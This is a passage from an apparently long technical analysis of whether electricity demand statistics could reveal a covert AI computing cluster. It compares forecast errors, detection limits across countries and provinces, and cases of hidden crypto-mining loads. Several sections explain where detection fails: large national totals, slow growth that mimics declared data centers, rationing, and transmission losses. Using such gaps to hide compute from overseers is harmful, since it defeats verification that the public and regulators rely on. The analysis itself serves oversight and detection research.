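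Weather explains little of the annual error in this case. The country had its second-warmest financial year on record, but extra cooling partly offset the reduced heating, so the net effect was 0.2% of demand. An inspector who corrected for weather alone would still have 3.8 TWh to explain, equivalent to a constant load of about 440 MW. To correct for factories as well, the inspector would need their meter readings, which an outsider may not have.

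A small error in the total can also hide large errors in its parts. In Victoria, AEMO overestimated industrial use by 20%, but an unexplained excess almost exactly canceled this, so the state's total was off by only 0.5%.

The unexplained residual can change sharply from one year to the next. It was 3.3% of consumption in 2023–24 but only 0.4% the year before. An inspector who based an alarm threshold on the earlier year would have raised an alarm in the later one.

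### Why the error does not average away

Random errors tend to cancel over time. If monthly residuals are independent and have a standard deviation of 2%, their twelve-month average has a standard deviation of 2% ÷ √12, or 0.58%. A steady load would therefore be much easier to detect in annual data than in data for a single month.

However, real residuals tend to persist. A factory that opens in March still raises demand in April, and a model that underestimates the growth of electric heating will predict too little demand all winter. The table shows the effect of this persistence when each month's residual is, on average, a fixed share of the previous month's.

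| Share carried over | Noise in the twelve-month average | Equivalent number of independent months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.94% | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.40% | 2 |

With a share of 0.8, a full year of data reduces the noise only as much as two independent months would. Waiting longer still helps, but slowly. Persistence also makes false alarms more convincing, because an inspector would expect a hidden cluster to cause a steady unexplained excess.

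Errors can also persist across years. Consumption in New South Wales exceeded the forecast in all five years of AEMO's record, and Tasmania's fell short in four of them. Five years are too few to rule out chance, and these are forecast errors rather than the errors that remain after accounting for the actual weather.

Combining regions has a similar limit because their errors can move together. If two regions of equal size each have 2% noise, their combined noise is 1.4% when the errors are independent, but still 2% when they always move together. Neighboring regions share weather, and all five Australian regions needed less heating than expected in 2023–24. Such weather effects often don't cancel within one country, but they largely do worldwide. The IEA estimates that changes in heating and cooling altered world demand by less than 10 TWh in 2025. Including temperature in the model removes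 much of the shared error, though regions can still share errors from factors the model omits, such as humidity.

They can also share mistakes in the data. Australian consumption exceeded the original 2021–22 forecast in every region, by 5.0% overall. AEMO had based its forecast for smaller businesses on historical figures that it later revised, and the updated forecast was off by only 1.1%. The revision moved the baseline by about 7 TWh, more than twice the running example's annual use.

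The other inputs also change after publication. Australian solar installers have up to a year to file the paperwork that AEMO uses to count rooftop panels. Economic figures can change even later. China's statistics bureau raised its estimate of 2023 GDP by 2.7% in December 2024, after an economic census. In the invented January above, raising the output index from 104 to 107 would add 180 MW to the baseline and reduce the residual from 210 MW to 30 MW. A revision that raised every past year by the same proportion would change the residual much less, because the regression coefficient would change to compensate.

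### Loads that grow slowly or started long ago

Even a perfect weather model would miss a hidden load that grew at a steady rate. Suppose the state in the example added 300 MW of hidden load evenly over the 60 months of data, or 5 MW a month. This would raise the trend coefficient, r, from 8 to 13 MW a month and leave every residual unchanged, so the regression couldn't be used to separate the hidden load from ordinary growth.

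The trend term even absorbs part of a sudden start. If the whole 300 MW switched on halfway through the data, a regression with no trend term would leave residuals of about 150 MW above and below the average. Adding a trend term would tilt the fitted line upward and reduce the typical residual from the cluster to 75 MW.

An inspector can avoid this by fitting the baseline only to years before the suspected start and extending the trend forward, but the prediction is then less certain. With ten years of annual data and 1% noise, the standard error of the prediction is 1.2% one year ahead and 1.7% eight years ahead, even if the underlying trend continues in a straight line.

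*Your Grid Has a New Neighbor*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes how US utilities in the 1970s assumed that two decades of steady growth in demand would continue. They overlooked slower economic growth, conservation and rising energy costs, and spent billions of dollars on capacity for demand that never appeared. An inspector using their forecast as a baseline would have found actual demand far below it, and a hidden load could have gone unnoticed in that gap.

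A cluster that was already running when the data began would raise the constant, a, from 4,000 to 4,300 MW and again leave the residuals unchanged. The inspector would see a change only if the cluster shut down or expanded. Ending the baseline in 2018, before AI clusters of this size existed, would solve that problem, but the inspector would then have to extend the trend across eight years that include a pandemic and the spread of electric vehicles.

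### Declared data centers and electric vehicles

Legitimate new uses of electricity can grow faster than past trends predict. S&P Global reported that in China in 2025, electricity use by information technology services rose 17.0% and use for vehicle charging and battery swapping rose 48.8%. In Guizhou, a southwestern province with many data centers, use by internet data services rose 95%. For every 100 TWh in such a category, misjudging annual growth by 2.6 percentage points shifts the baseline by 2.6 TWh, which is as much as the running example uses in a year.

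The inspector could instead subtract the published figure for the category and model only the rest. But if the state has counted the hidden cluster in that category, the subtraction removes its load too.

Electric vehicles are the easier of the two to estimate, because governments register cars. AEMO still underestimated Australia's June 2024 fleet by 30%, expecting 155,000 vehicles when there were 222,000. If each car uses a plausible 2.5 MWh a year, the missed demand averages only 19 MW. A miscount would have to reach about a million cars to match a 300 MW cluster, which is possible in a country with tens of millions of electric vehicles.

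Data center consumption is much less certain. *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) notes that published estimates of the world's data center consumption in 2020 ranged from 196 to 1,200 TWh. The difference equals a constant load of about 114,000 MW all year.

Wang and colleagues trace the disagreement to weaknesses in both of the usual methods. Some researchers multiply the number of servers by an assumed power use per server. But servers may be anywhere from under 10% to nearly 100% busy, and a whole site can use 1.1 to more than 2 times as much electricity as its computing equipment. Others start from metered electricity totals, but these often place data centers in broad commercial categories, and a data center inside a larger building may share its meter with offices.

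In China, several agencies oversee data center projects, and grid companies often learn about a site only when its operator requests a connection. They then rely on the demand the operator declares. The European Union has required larger data centers, currently those of 500 kW and above, to report their energy use since 2024, but the reports are not directly linked to electricity meters, and Wang and colleagues recommend adding such a link.

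The United States has better electricity data than most countries but still uses models to estimate how much electricity data centers use. Its data centers used about 176 TWh in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. An error of 1.5% in that figure would equal the annual use of the cluster in the running example. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will use 11.8% of the country's electricity in 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%.

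PJM, whose territory includes the data centers of northern Virginia, has started to check the accuracy of its data center forecasts. *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026) describes a plan to publish the results every May, and lists the speed at which new sites increase their electricity use as one source of uncertainty. In response, MPC (2026), Maryland's advocate for utility customers, asked whether PJM had adjusted the data center figures for weather. Data centers use more electricity for cooling in hot weather, so comparing a hot year with a forecast that assumes normal weather could make their growth look larger than it was.

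US data center operators have had no standard duty to report their electricity use. Maksimov's *Information Is Power* cites a 2024 review of 13 large AI data center operators, of which only Meta and Apple regularly reported data center electricity separately from the rest of the company's use. In March 2026, the EIA launched voluntary pilot surveys covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area (EIA, 2026). The agency's head told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that the pilots were a step toward a mandatory national survey (EIA).

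The EIA proposed a national survey on November 27, 2026, of every data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, an estimated 1,400 respondents. The survey would run in 2027 and ask about the previous year. The notice does not specify whether answering would be mandatory, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Public comments are open until January 26, 2027.

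Two other measures would collect data from utilities instead. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that a bill Congress passed on December 1 would require EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of power companies. Federal regulators have also approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads.

These measures could replace much of the modeling with measured consumption. But EIA would publish the new survey's results only as totals, so an outside inspector could use them to improve a national baseline but not to check individual sites.

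## How does a few hundred megawatts compare with the error in large and small countries?

A good baseline for a whole country's annual demand can still be off by about 1%, and by 3% in a bad year. An error of 1% is about 21 MW in Iceland and about 11,800 MW in China, or some 40 times the 300 MW in the running example. A short formula converts such an error into the smallest load a test can reliably detect.

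### The smallest detectable load

The inspector first chooses a false-alarm probability, here 5%. If residuals follow the bell curve, 5% of them exceed 1.645 times the noise when there is no hidden load, so the alarm threshold goes at that point. A hidden load shifts the whole curve upward by its own size. For the alarm to sound 80% of the time, the center of the shifted curve must lie 0.842 times the noise above the threshold. The smallest detectable load is therefore

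(1.645 + 0.842) × noise = 2.49 × noise.

One TWh a year is 114 MW on average, so a 1% error produces 1.14 MW of noise for every TWh of annual demand. Multiplying by 2.49 gives a smallest detectable load of 2.84 MW per TWh. A 300 MW load is then just detectable in a system that uses

300 ÷ 2.84 = 106 TWh a year.

In a country that uses 20 TWh a year, a 1% error in the demand statistics is 23 MW, and the smallest detectable load is 57 MW. With the same percentage error in China, the smallest detectable load is 29,400 MW. All the data centers in the United States drew an average of about 20,000 MW in 2023, so a load that large could go undetected in China's statistics.

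The test can still detect a load below the limit, but less often. With a 1% error, it would detect a 300 MW load 68% of the time in Kazakhstan, 14% of the time in France and 5.3% of the time in China, which is barely above the test's 5% false-alarm rate.

The formula assumes one year of data, a cluster that runs all year and a baseline that contains none of its load. A cluster that draws 300 MW for only 100 days averages 82 MW over the year, which is detectable only in a system that uses 29 TWh a year or less. If each year's error were independent, it would take about 18 years of data to detect a steady 300 MW in France and about 9,600 years in China.

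A 5% false-alarm probability is also high for an inspector who watches many countries. Testing 40 countries a year would produce two false alarms on average. Cutting the probability to 1% raises the multiplier from 2.49 to 3.17 and lowers the limit for a 300 MW load from 106 TWh to 83 TWh.

### Countries, provinces and states compared

In the table, "m" marks a measured figure, taken or calculated from official totals, "e" marks an estimate or a rounded value, and "a" marks an assumption. Every error percentage is an assumption, and the smallest detectable load depends on it. The growth spread is the standard deviation of annual growth over about ten years. Most demand figures are for 2025. Those for Iceland and North Korea are for 2024, and India's is for the fiscal year that ended in March 2026.

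| System | Demand, TWh | Share taken by 100 / 300 / 900 MW | Growth spread, points | Assumed error and its basis | Smallest detectable load | Wait for annual figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,368 m | 0.008 / 0.025 / 0.08% | 2.2 m | 1%, Australian market | 29,400 MW | 17 days |
| United States | 4,195 m | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.19% | 2 e | 1%, Australian market | 11,900 MW | 2 months |
| India | 1,707 m | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.46% | 3.5 m | 1.5%, monsoon | 7,300 MW | Days, from daily reports |
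| France | 446 m | 0.2 / 0.6 / 1.8% | 3 e | 1%, Australian market | 1,270 MW | 2 days |
| Kazakhstan | 125 m | 0.7 / 2.1 / 6.3% | 2 e | 1.5%, growth spread | 530 MW | Under 4 weeks |
| Ireland | 33 m | 2.7 / 8.0 / 24% | 1.8 m | 1.5%, growth spread | 140 MW | 6 months |
| Iceland | 18.7 e | 4.7 / 14 / 42% | 2–3 e | 2%, smelter output | 106 MW | 14 months |
| North Korea | 25.3 e | 3.5 / 10 / 31% | Unknown | 20%, rival estimates | 1,440 MW | About a year |
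| Guangdong | 900 e | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.9% | 3–4 a | 2%, Australian states | 5,100 MW | 2 months |
| Jiangsu | 850 e | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.9% | 3–4 a | 2%, Australian states | 4,800 MW | 2 months |
| Shanghai | 209 m | 0.4 / 1.3 / 3.8% | 3–4 a | 2%, Australian states | 1,190 MW | 2–5 months |
| Hainan | 50 e | 1.8 / 5.3 / 16% | 5 a | 3%, Australian states | 430 MW | 2 months |
| Tibet | 15 e | 6 / 18 / 53% | 5 a | 3%, Australian states | 130 MW | 2 months |
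| Texas | 500 e | 0.2 / 0.5 / 1.6% | 3 a | 2%, Australian states | 2,800 MW | 2 months |
| Vermont | 5.5 e | 16 / 48 / 143% | 2 a | 3%, Australian states | 47 MW | 2 months |

Most of the error assumptions come from Australian data because few other operators publish a record of their forecast errors. The typical error in AEMO's year-ahead forecasts was 1.3% for the whole market and up to 3.6% for single states.

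The growth spread is a rough upper limit on the noise. An inspector with no data on weather or the economy could predict that demand will grow at its average past rate, and would be wrong by about the spread. A useful model would have a smaller error.

### The largest systems

China's electricity consumption has grown by between 3.1% and 10.3% a year since 2016, when it was 5,919.8 TWh. Growth exceeded 5% in seven of the past ten years, according to Beijing News' *全球首次!中国10万亿用电量背后的新动能* (2026). To detect a 300 MW load, the inspector would have to explain each year's total to within 0.01%, or about 1 TWh. The revision to the 2024 total was at least 15 times that.

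A cluster is not much easier to find in the totals for large provinces, since Guangdong and Jiangsu each use about twice as much electricity as France. Figures for a single industry narrow the search more. Jiangsu's makers of computers, communications equipment and other electronics used more than 50 TWh in 2025, according to Ding's *2025年全社会用电量超10万亿千瓦时,意味着什么*, so a 300 MW cluster counted in that industry would be about 5% of its total. But the industry is changing quickly, and one chipmaker in Wuxi increased its electricity use by more than 43% that year.

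For the United States, two EIA figures for the growth in generation in 2025 differ by more than the cluster would use. EIA reports from its monthly data that generation rose 2.8% to 4,430 TWh, an increase of about 121 TWh. A separate EIA article puts the increase in the 48 contiguous states at 93 TWh. Alaska and Hawaii generate far too little to account for the remaining 28 TWh, which averages 3,200 MW, so the two series probably cover different sets of plants. In addition, 3.3% of the electricity Americans consume is never sold, because factories and businesses generate it for themselves, according to EIA's *Use of electricity*. That is about 139 TWh, or 53 times what the running example uses in a year.

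Estimates of annual US electricity use also keep changing. In December 2025, with three weeks of the year left, EIA expected a total of 4,199 TWh for 2025 (Reuters, *US power use to reach record highs in 2025 and 2026*, 2025). Two months later, the figure was 4,195 TWh (Reuters, *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*, 2026). The 4 TWh difference equals a constant load of 457 MW over a year.

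Predicting demand a year in advance is harder still, partly because of data centers. In late 2025, EIA cut its forecast of 2026 generation from 4,382 to 4,327 TWh in a single month. Utility Dive reported that the agency had reviewed how much demand from large new customers had actually arrived, particularly in Texas. By November 2026, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) put 2026 generation at almost 4,390 TWh, citing commercial demand and a hot summer. Compared with that figure, the reduced forecast was about 63 TWh too low, an error of 1.5% or 7,200 MW, and the forecast it replaced was nearly right. An inspector who had relied on the reduced forecast would now see an excess 24 times the size of the running example.

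India's accounts are steadier. The Central Electricity Authority's *Power Supply Position Report* (2025) gave a provisional requirement, meaning the energy supplied plus an estimate of unmet demand, of 1,695.2 TWh for the fiscal year 2024–25. The Ministry of Power's *Power Sector at a Glance* now gives 1,694.0 TWh. Averaged over the year, the revision is 140 MW, less than half the running example.

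In India, the obstacle is the variation in demand itself. Over ten years, annual growth in the electricity requirement ranged from −1.2% to 9.7%. Growth fell from 4.2% in 2024–25 to 0.8% the next year, a drop of 3.4 percentage points, or about 57 TWh. Much of that drop came from the early monsoon, and the IEA puts the year's cooling degree days around 10% below those of 2024. A weather model would therefore remove a large part of the drop, but it would have to leave an error of no more than 0.06% to make 300 MW detectable.

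### France and Kazakhstan

France's transmission operator, RTE (2026), released its first results for 2025 on January 2, 2026. Its later and fuller account, *Consumption remained stable in 2025 at a lower level than pre-crisis*, puts gross consumption at 446.1 TWh, or 451 TWh after correcting for weather and the calendar. The 4.9 TWh correction is nearly twice the energy in the running example.

French homes rely heavily on electric heating, so small changes in temperature noticeably affect electricity demand. The first quarter of 2025 was 1.2°C colder than the same quarter a year earlier, and RTE estimates that this added almost 6 TWh to demand, or an average of roughly 2,300 MW per degree. A 300 MW cluster running throughout the quarter would add as much to demand as a 0.13°C drop in the quarter's average temperature.

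Part of the French total is an estimate. RTE puts the solar power that households and businesses used on their own premises at 2.9 TWh in 2025, up from 2 TWh in 2024. An error of a third in the 2025 figure would equal about 110 MW, averaged over the year.

French figures also show why an inspector should compare growth before comparing levels. Energethique, which compiles French electricity statistics, puts 2025 consumption at 432.7 TWh, which is 13.4 TWh below RTE's total, or 1,530 MW of average power. Yet Energethique reports growth of 1.1% and RTE 0.9%, a difference equivalent to only about 100 MW. Most of the gap between the totals is the same every year, so it doesn't affect comparisons with a baseline built from the same series. Similarly, the IEA puts China's net demand at just over 9,500 TWh, some 870 TWh below the official figure, but the two growth rates are 5.1% and 5.0%.

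The cluster would again be easier to detect in a single category than in the national total. Dedicated data centers on France's transmission grid used almost 1 TWh in 2025, or about 114 MW on average, and their connections range from 40 to 240 MW. A 300 MW cluster would need a larger connection than any of them has and would use more than twice as much electricity as all of them together. RTE could hardly overlook such a customer, though an outsider looking only at the national total could miss it.

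Kazakhstan is close to the limit. The grid company KEGOC reports that consumption rose 3.8% to 124.6 TWh in 2025, a total repeated in Kabar's *Kazakhstan unveils electricity generation by solar power plants in 2025* (2026). A 300 MW cluster would use 2.1% of that total, which is more than half of the year's growth. The inspector would meet the 80% detection standard if the error were 0.85% or less, but not with the 1.5% assumed in the table.

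### Ireland, where the data settle the question

The estimate for Ireland needs fewer assumptions, because the country's Central Statistics Office publishes eleven years of metered consumption with data centers shown separately. Total consumption grew by an average of 3.0% a year, with a spread of 1.8 percentage points. On annual consumption of 33 TWh, that spread equals an average load of 68 MW. An inspector who assumed average growth and knew nothing about the weather could detect a sudden new load of about 170 MW.

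The running example, a 300 MW cluster, is well above that limit. It would use 2.63 TWh a year, adding 8.0% to Irish consumption, while the largest annual increase in the record was 5.4%, in 2021. Data centers account for much of the growth in Irish consumption. Their use rose gradually from 1.24 TWh in 2015 to 7.66 TWh in 2025, when it was 23% of the national total. Their largest increase from one quarter to the next was 125 GWh, compared with the roughly 660 GWh the cluster would add in a quarter.

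Ireland's declared data centers increased their electricity use by 690 GWh in 2025, an average of 79 MW. A covert operator who tried to blend in by growing at the same pace would need almost four years to reach 300 MW.

Ireland's Central Statistics Office can use customer records that outsiders lack. The source data have no category for data centers, so the office searches customer names for known operators, reads industry reports and checks what business the highest-consuming customers are in. That last check would lead it to an undeclared 300 MW site whatever name was on the account. However, the office didn't publish its 2025 data, including *Metered Electricity Consumption 2025* (2026), until July 7, 2026. The grid's hourly load data could reveal a sudden change long before then.

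### How the verdicts depend on the assumed error

The assumed error matters most for medium-sized systems. The next table gives the smallest detectable load for errors of 0.3%, 1% and 3%.

| System | 0.3% error | 1% error | 3% error | Is 300 MW detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,800 MW | 29,400 MW | 88,300 MW | No |
| United States | 3,600 MW | 11,900 MW | 35,700 MW | No |
| India | 1,450 MW | 4,850 MW | 14,500 MW | No |
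| Guangdong | 770 MW | 2,600 MW | 7,700 MW | No |
| Jiangsu | 720 MW | 2,400 MW | 7,200 MW | No |
| Texas | 430 MW | 1,420 MW | 4,300 MW | No |
| France | 380 MW | 1,270 MW | 3,800 MW | No |
| Shanghai | 180 MW | 590 MW | 1,780 MW | Only at 0.3% |
| Kazakhstan | 106 MW | 350 MW | 1,060 MW | Only at 0.3% |
| Hainan | 43 MW | 140 MW | 430 MW | At 0.3% and 1% |
| Ireland | 28 MW | 94 MW | 280 MW | Yes |
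| Iceland | 16 MW | 53 MW | 160 MW | Yes |
| Tibet | 13 MW | 43 MW | 130 MW | Yes |
| Vermont | 5 MW | 16 MW | 47 MW | Yes |

With an error of 0.3%, 300 MW is detectable in systems that use up to 352 TWh. That limit falls to 106 TWh at an error of 1% and 35 TWh at 3%. Only the table's verdicts for Shanghai, Kazakhstan and Hainan depend on which error is right.

For a larger cluster, detection depends on the error in larger systems. At 900 MW, these are France, Texas, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Shanghai and Kazakhstan. In the first four, the error would have to be near 0.3% to reveal the load. In Shanghai and Kazakhstan, the load would be detectable at 1% error but not at 3%. National totals for China, the United States and India would not reveal even a 900 MW cluster. At 3% error, a 100 MW cluster would be detectable in only one of the 14 systems, Vermont.

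An error as low as 0.3% is probably unrealistic. Australia came close in 2022–23, when AEMO could not explain 0.4% of consumption, but the figure was eight times higher a year later. Even before any modeling, the official data are barely precise to 0.3%. The revision to China's 2024 total was between 0.15% and 0.35%, and EIA's two figures for US growth in 2025 differ by about 0.6% of generation.

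### Small countries with one very large customer

The formula treats noise as a fixed percentage of demand, as if the noise came from thousands of small, unrelated errors. In a small country, one customer can account for a large share of demand, and the noise then depends on what that customer does.

Iceland is the extreme case. Heavy industry, mostly aluminum smelting, used 14.3 TWh in 2016, an average of about 1,630 MW and 77.3% of the country's electricity, according to *Electricity consumption in Iceland 2016* (2017), a dataset from Orkustofnun, the national energy authority. Homes and businesses in the category "conventional use" averaged only 375 MW. A 300 MW cluster would add 80% to that, but a cutback at one smelter could offset the increase in the national total. In October 2025 an electrical failure stopped about two-thirds of production at the Grundartangi smelter, a loss of demand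 comparable to what such a cluster would add.

Smelters' electricity use is easy to model because making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 MWh and the companies report their output. If an inspector could estimate heavy industry's use to within 3%, the error in that estimate would be 49 MW, and the smallest detectable load would be about 120 MW.

Iceland's recent national figures are less helpful than its small size suggests. Statistics Iceland (2026) put the economy's energy use in 2024 at 168.7 petajoules, of which 40% was electricity. At 3.6 petajoules per TWh, that is 18.7 TWh of electricity, but because the percentage is rounded, the total could be anywhere from 18.5 to 19.0 TWh, an uncertainty of about ±27 MW in average demand. The figures were published on February 25, 2026, almost 14 months after the year ended.

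Customers that switch on and off add another kind of noise. Slovenia drew 956.4 GWh from its transmission network in October 2025, 7.3% more than a year earlier and 8.7% above forecast, according to Serbia Energy's *Slovenia electricity consumption surges in October driven by pumped storage hydropower*. More than half of the 65 GWh increase came from one plant, Avče, which uses electricity to pump water uphill and later generates power as the water runs back down. An inspector can remove this noise by excluding pumping from demand, as RTE does in France, where pumping used 8.1 TWh in 2025. Even without that correction, a 300 MW cluster would have stood out in Slovenia, because it would have used 223 GWh that month.

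### Small provinces in large countries

A load too small to notice in national demand can exceed the entire demand of a small state. The Central Electricity Authority's *Energy Power Supply Position Report (Provisional)* (2025) gives the energy required in each Indian state in April 2025. In the northeast, Mizoram needed 60 GWh (an average of 83 MW), Nagaland 76 GWh and Manipur 86 GWh. A 300 MW cluster would use 216 GWh in a month, which would more than quadruple Mizoram's demand but add 0.15% to India's.

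An inspector would not need a statistical model to notice that if the cluster appeared in the state's figure. It might not appear there, because the state figures leave out customers that draw power directly from the interstate transmission system. The report's regional totals include them. India's northeastern region needed 1,651 GWh that month, so a directly connected cluster would add 13% to the regional total and open a gap between that total and the sum of the states. Comparing the two is a simple check. The report rounds to the nearest GWh, which adds less than 1 MW of error to each figure.

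Chinese provinces are harder to check because outsiders often have to work from adjusted data. For example, when its estimate for a province's latest year looks unreliable, Ember uses an earlier year as the benchmark. This is sensible for describing the power mix, but it could hide a new cluster from an inspector. A cluster in Tibet or Hainan could make the latest year look wrong, and the older benchmark would then pull the estimate back toward the level before the cluster existed.

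### Countries with heavy losses or rationing

Outside estimates of North Korea's electricity supply differ by more than 300 MW, although by size alone it should be among the easiest countries to monitor. A 300 MW load would take about a tenth of the 25.3 TWh that South Korea's statistics agency estimates the North generated in 2024, as The Korea Times (2026) reports. For 2020, the agency put supply at 23.9 TWh and the Nautilus Institute, an American research group, put it at 14 TWh, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Energy Sector* (2023). The gap averages 1,100 MW. Most of it concerns coal, since the two estimates of thermal generation are 11.2 and 3.3 TWh. The table's 20% error is half the gap, expressed as a share of the higher estimate, and is little more than a guess.

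Losses are also larger than the hidden load. NK Insider's *2026* cites the CIA World Factbook for North Korea's annual production of about 22.4 TWh, of which transmission loses 18.3%, or about 470 MW. However, losses hide a cluster only if their size is uncertain. If the country lost exactly 18.3% every year, an unmetered 300 MW load would stand out because it would raise the apparent loss rate to 30%. In a country that generates 25 TWh, an uncertainty of two percentage points in the loss rate creates 57 MW of noise and makes loads below about 140 MW undetectable. With an uncertainty of ten points, which is plausible where theft is common and few customers have working meters, the limit rises to about 710 MW.

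Rationing weakens the test, and better measurement can't fix this. When customers want more electricity than a country can supply, the available supply limits national consumption. A new cluster then takes power from other users, and the national total doesn't change. In 2009–10, India's supply fell 84 TWh short of the requirement, an average of 9,600 MW over the year. By 2025–26 the shortfall was only 0.5 TWh, so a new load in India now raises generation almost one for one.

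North Korea still rations electricity. 38 North's *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026) reports that the grid gives priority to the military and industry, and that households often get power in the morning and only sometimes later in the day. An inspector would have to look for customers who were losing power. Satellite images taken at night show the country growing brighter overall between June 2023 and June 2026, which is weak evidence against a large new load that took electricity from homes. Such a load is still possible, because supply may also have grown and many households now light their rooms with solar panels and batteries.

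An inspector may learn more from North Korea's power supply than from its demand statistics. The country has built no new coal plants in the past decade, and its hydroelectric projects are small and visible from space. The five Orangchon stations, ordered in 1981 and finished in 2022, have a combined capacity of 134 MW, so even at full output all year they would meet less than half of the running example's demand.

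## Have unrecorded loads of this size been noticed before?

Electricity figures have not yet revealed a covert AI cluster, so the arithmetic has to be tested on other loads. The closest match is cryptocurrency mining, in which miners use computers to make enormous numbers of guesses and earn coins such as Bitcoin for the right ones. Mining machines run day and night, so they add a nearly flat load, as an AI cluster would. In several countries, unlicensed miners have together drawn hundreds or thousands of megawatts without telling the authorities.

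### Kazakhstan's jump in demand

China began forcing cryptocurrency miners out in May 2021, and many moved to Kazakhstan. CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan’s Crypto Miners Face New Regulations After Contributing to Power Shortages* (2021) reports that the country's share of the world's hashrate, the number of guesses miners make per second, roughly doubled within six months. By the end of September, the energy ministry had drafted proposals to stop connecting new mines and to limit existing ones, according to the Prime Minister's *In the next five years, new stations with gas generation*. The government had therefore noticed the load within about four months.

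Kazakhstan's government noticed the load because the national total had changed. On November 5 the vice minister of energy, Murat Zhurebekov, said that consumption had grown by about 8%, or 1,000 to 1,200 MW, in ten months, compared with the usual 1 to 2% a year. The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry* reports that he attributed the increase to crypto miners. He told reporters that only 50 mining companies had registered and that the rest "work in the shadows" (The Diplomat, 2021).

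His figure is too high because it counts all of the growth as mining. Kazakhstan used about 107 TWh in 2020, an average of 12,200 MW, so 8% growth is nearly 1,000 MW. Subtracting normal growth leaves 730 to 860 MW. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan gave a lower growth figure for all of 2021, 6.1%. That is about 4 percentage points above normal, or an average of 500 MW over the year. The load would have been larger by December because miners were still arriving.

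With the 1.5% error assumed earlier for Kazakhstan, the smallest detectable load in 2021 was about 485 MW. The miners' load was very close to that limit, so the case fits the formula but isn't a strong test of it.

Officials also had clues that an outside inspector might lack. Demand in the southern part of the grid grew 12%, twice the national rate, and power was running short, which gave them a reason to look for a cause. Even then, they could not identify miners from the total alone, and it was the well-known exodus of miners from China that pointed to mining. Qazaq Green's *Mining Gambit* (2022) reports that the grid operator KEGOC blamed the shortage partly on frequent breakdowns at power plants. The economy was also recovering from the pandemic, which would have raised demand anyway.

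The size of the jump is still unsettled. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* puts growth for all of 2021 at 8%. The difference between 8% and 6.1% is 2 TWh, or 230 MW on average, which is most of the load in the running example.

### Iran's internet shutdowns

Iranian officials also first blamed miners because of a rise in national electricity use. Bloomberg's *Bitcoin Mining Puts Pressure on Iran's Power Grids* reports that use rose 7% in the month to June 21, 2019, a spike the energy ministry called "unusual". The sites that officials could point to were tiny by comparison. RFE/RL's *The Bitcoin Bite* describes two mining farms in abandoned factories in Yazd province, with about 1,000 machines between them, which would draw about 1.5 MW at 1.5 kW each.

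The total load was much harder to measure. Fortune (2021) reported that Iran's 50 licensed mining centers used 209 MW in 2021 and that about 85% of mining was unlicensed. If that percentage refers to electricity, these figures imply a total near 1,400 MW. CoinGeek reports that the head of Tehran's electricity distribution company later gave the same total, from 427,000 machines.

Internet shutdowns then provided a rough test of how much power miners were using. Miners need a connection to earn coins, so a nationwide shutdown turns most of them off at a known time. Iran International reported that national load fell by 2,400 MW during the June 2025 shutdown, and that the state grid company, Tavanir, attributed the drop to illegal miners. But Iran was at war with Israel at the time. Offices had closed and many people had left Tehran, so miners probably accounted for only part of the drop.

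The Iranian parliament's research center made a more careful comparison using another shutdown, in the winter of 2025–26. It looked only at the hours from 3 to 5 a.m., when most businesses are closed, and found that average load was 930 MW lower a week after the shutdown began. عسگری (2026), in *۱۴ درصد ناترازی تابستان زیر سر ماینرها بود*, reports that the center also made an estimate from the hashrate, which is the number of guesses miners make each second. Iranian miners were making about 10 million trillion guesses a second at the end of 2025, and typical machines need 100 watts for every trillion guesses a second, which gives about 1,000 MW. The center's final range was 930 to 1,200 MW.

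That agreement is the best evidence from these cases that a national total can reveal such a load. At 930 MW, mining was about 1.3% of Iran's record demand of just over 70,000 MW. However, the researchers knew which day the load had switched off, which an inspector looking for a covert cluster would not know.

Estimates of Iran's mining load also conflict. The center found that the hashrate fell by four-fifths after the war of early 2026, which would leave about 200 MW of mining. In October, Tavanir's head put mining at more than 2,000 MW (عسگری, 2026, *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز سالانه 2.5میلیارد دلار به کشور خسارت می‌زند*). Unless many miners had returned by then, the tenfold difference is unexplained. Off-grid mining may account for some of it, since he said that part of the mining runs on gas-fired generators.

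Unrecorded loads have mostly been found locally. Iran has located 17,000 illegal sites since 2020. A national metering drive there also found about 3,000 MW of unmetered use, some of it mining, and Tavanir says the drive cut losses by about two percentage points from roughly 11%. The drive identified 6 TWh in all, which a 3,000 MW load would use in 83 days, so the 3,000 MW figure is probably a peak or covers only part of a year.

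In June 2026 the authorities were still offering rewards for tips, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). On December 2, more than seven years after the first spike, parliament approved an article under which unauthorized miners would forfeit their equipment and pay two to four times the cost of the energy they used, according to ПРАЙМ's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026).

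### Electricity theft in Malaysia

Malaysian cryptocurrency miners have mostly stolen their power by bypassing or tampering with meters. The energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that the main utility, Tenaga Nasional, had identified 13,827 premises suspected of this since 2020 and lost 4.6 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion. At a plausible price of 0.45 ringgit per kWh, the stolen power comes to about 10 TWh over 68 months, an average of a little over 200 MW, or 15 kW per building.

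Peninsular Malaysia, which Tenaga supplies, uses roughly 130 TWh a year. With a 1% error, the smallest detectable load there is 370 MW, so the thefts would not have stood out in the total even if they had all begun at once. Tenaga found them through building inspections and meters on local equipment, which show when more power enters a neighborhood than its customers' meters record. By the end of 2025, inspectors were also flying drones to look for unusual heat. The count of premises includes only those Tenaga found, so the real load may have been larger.

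### Did China's mining ban leave a mark?

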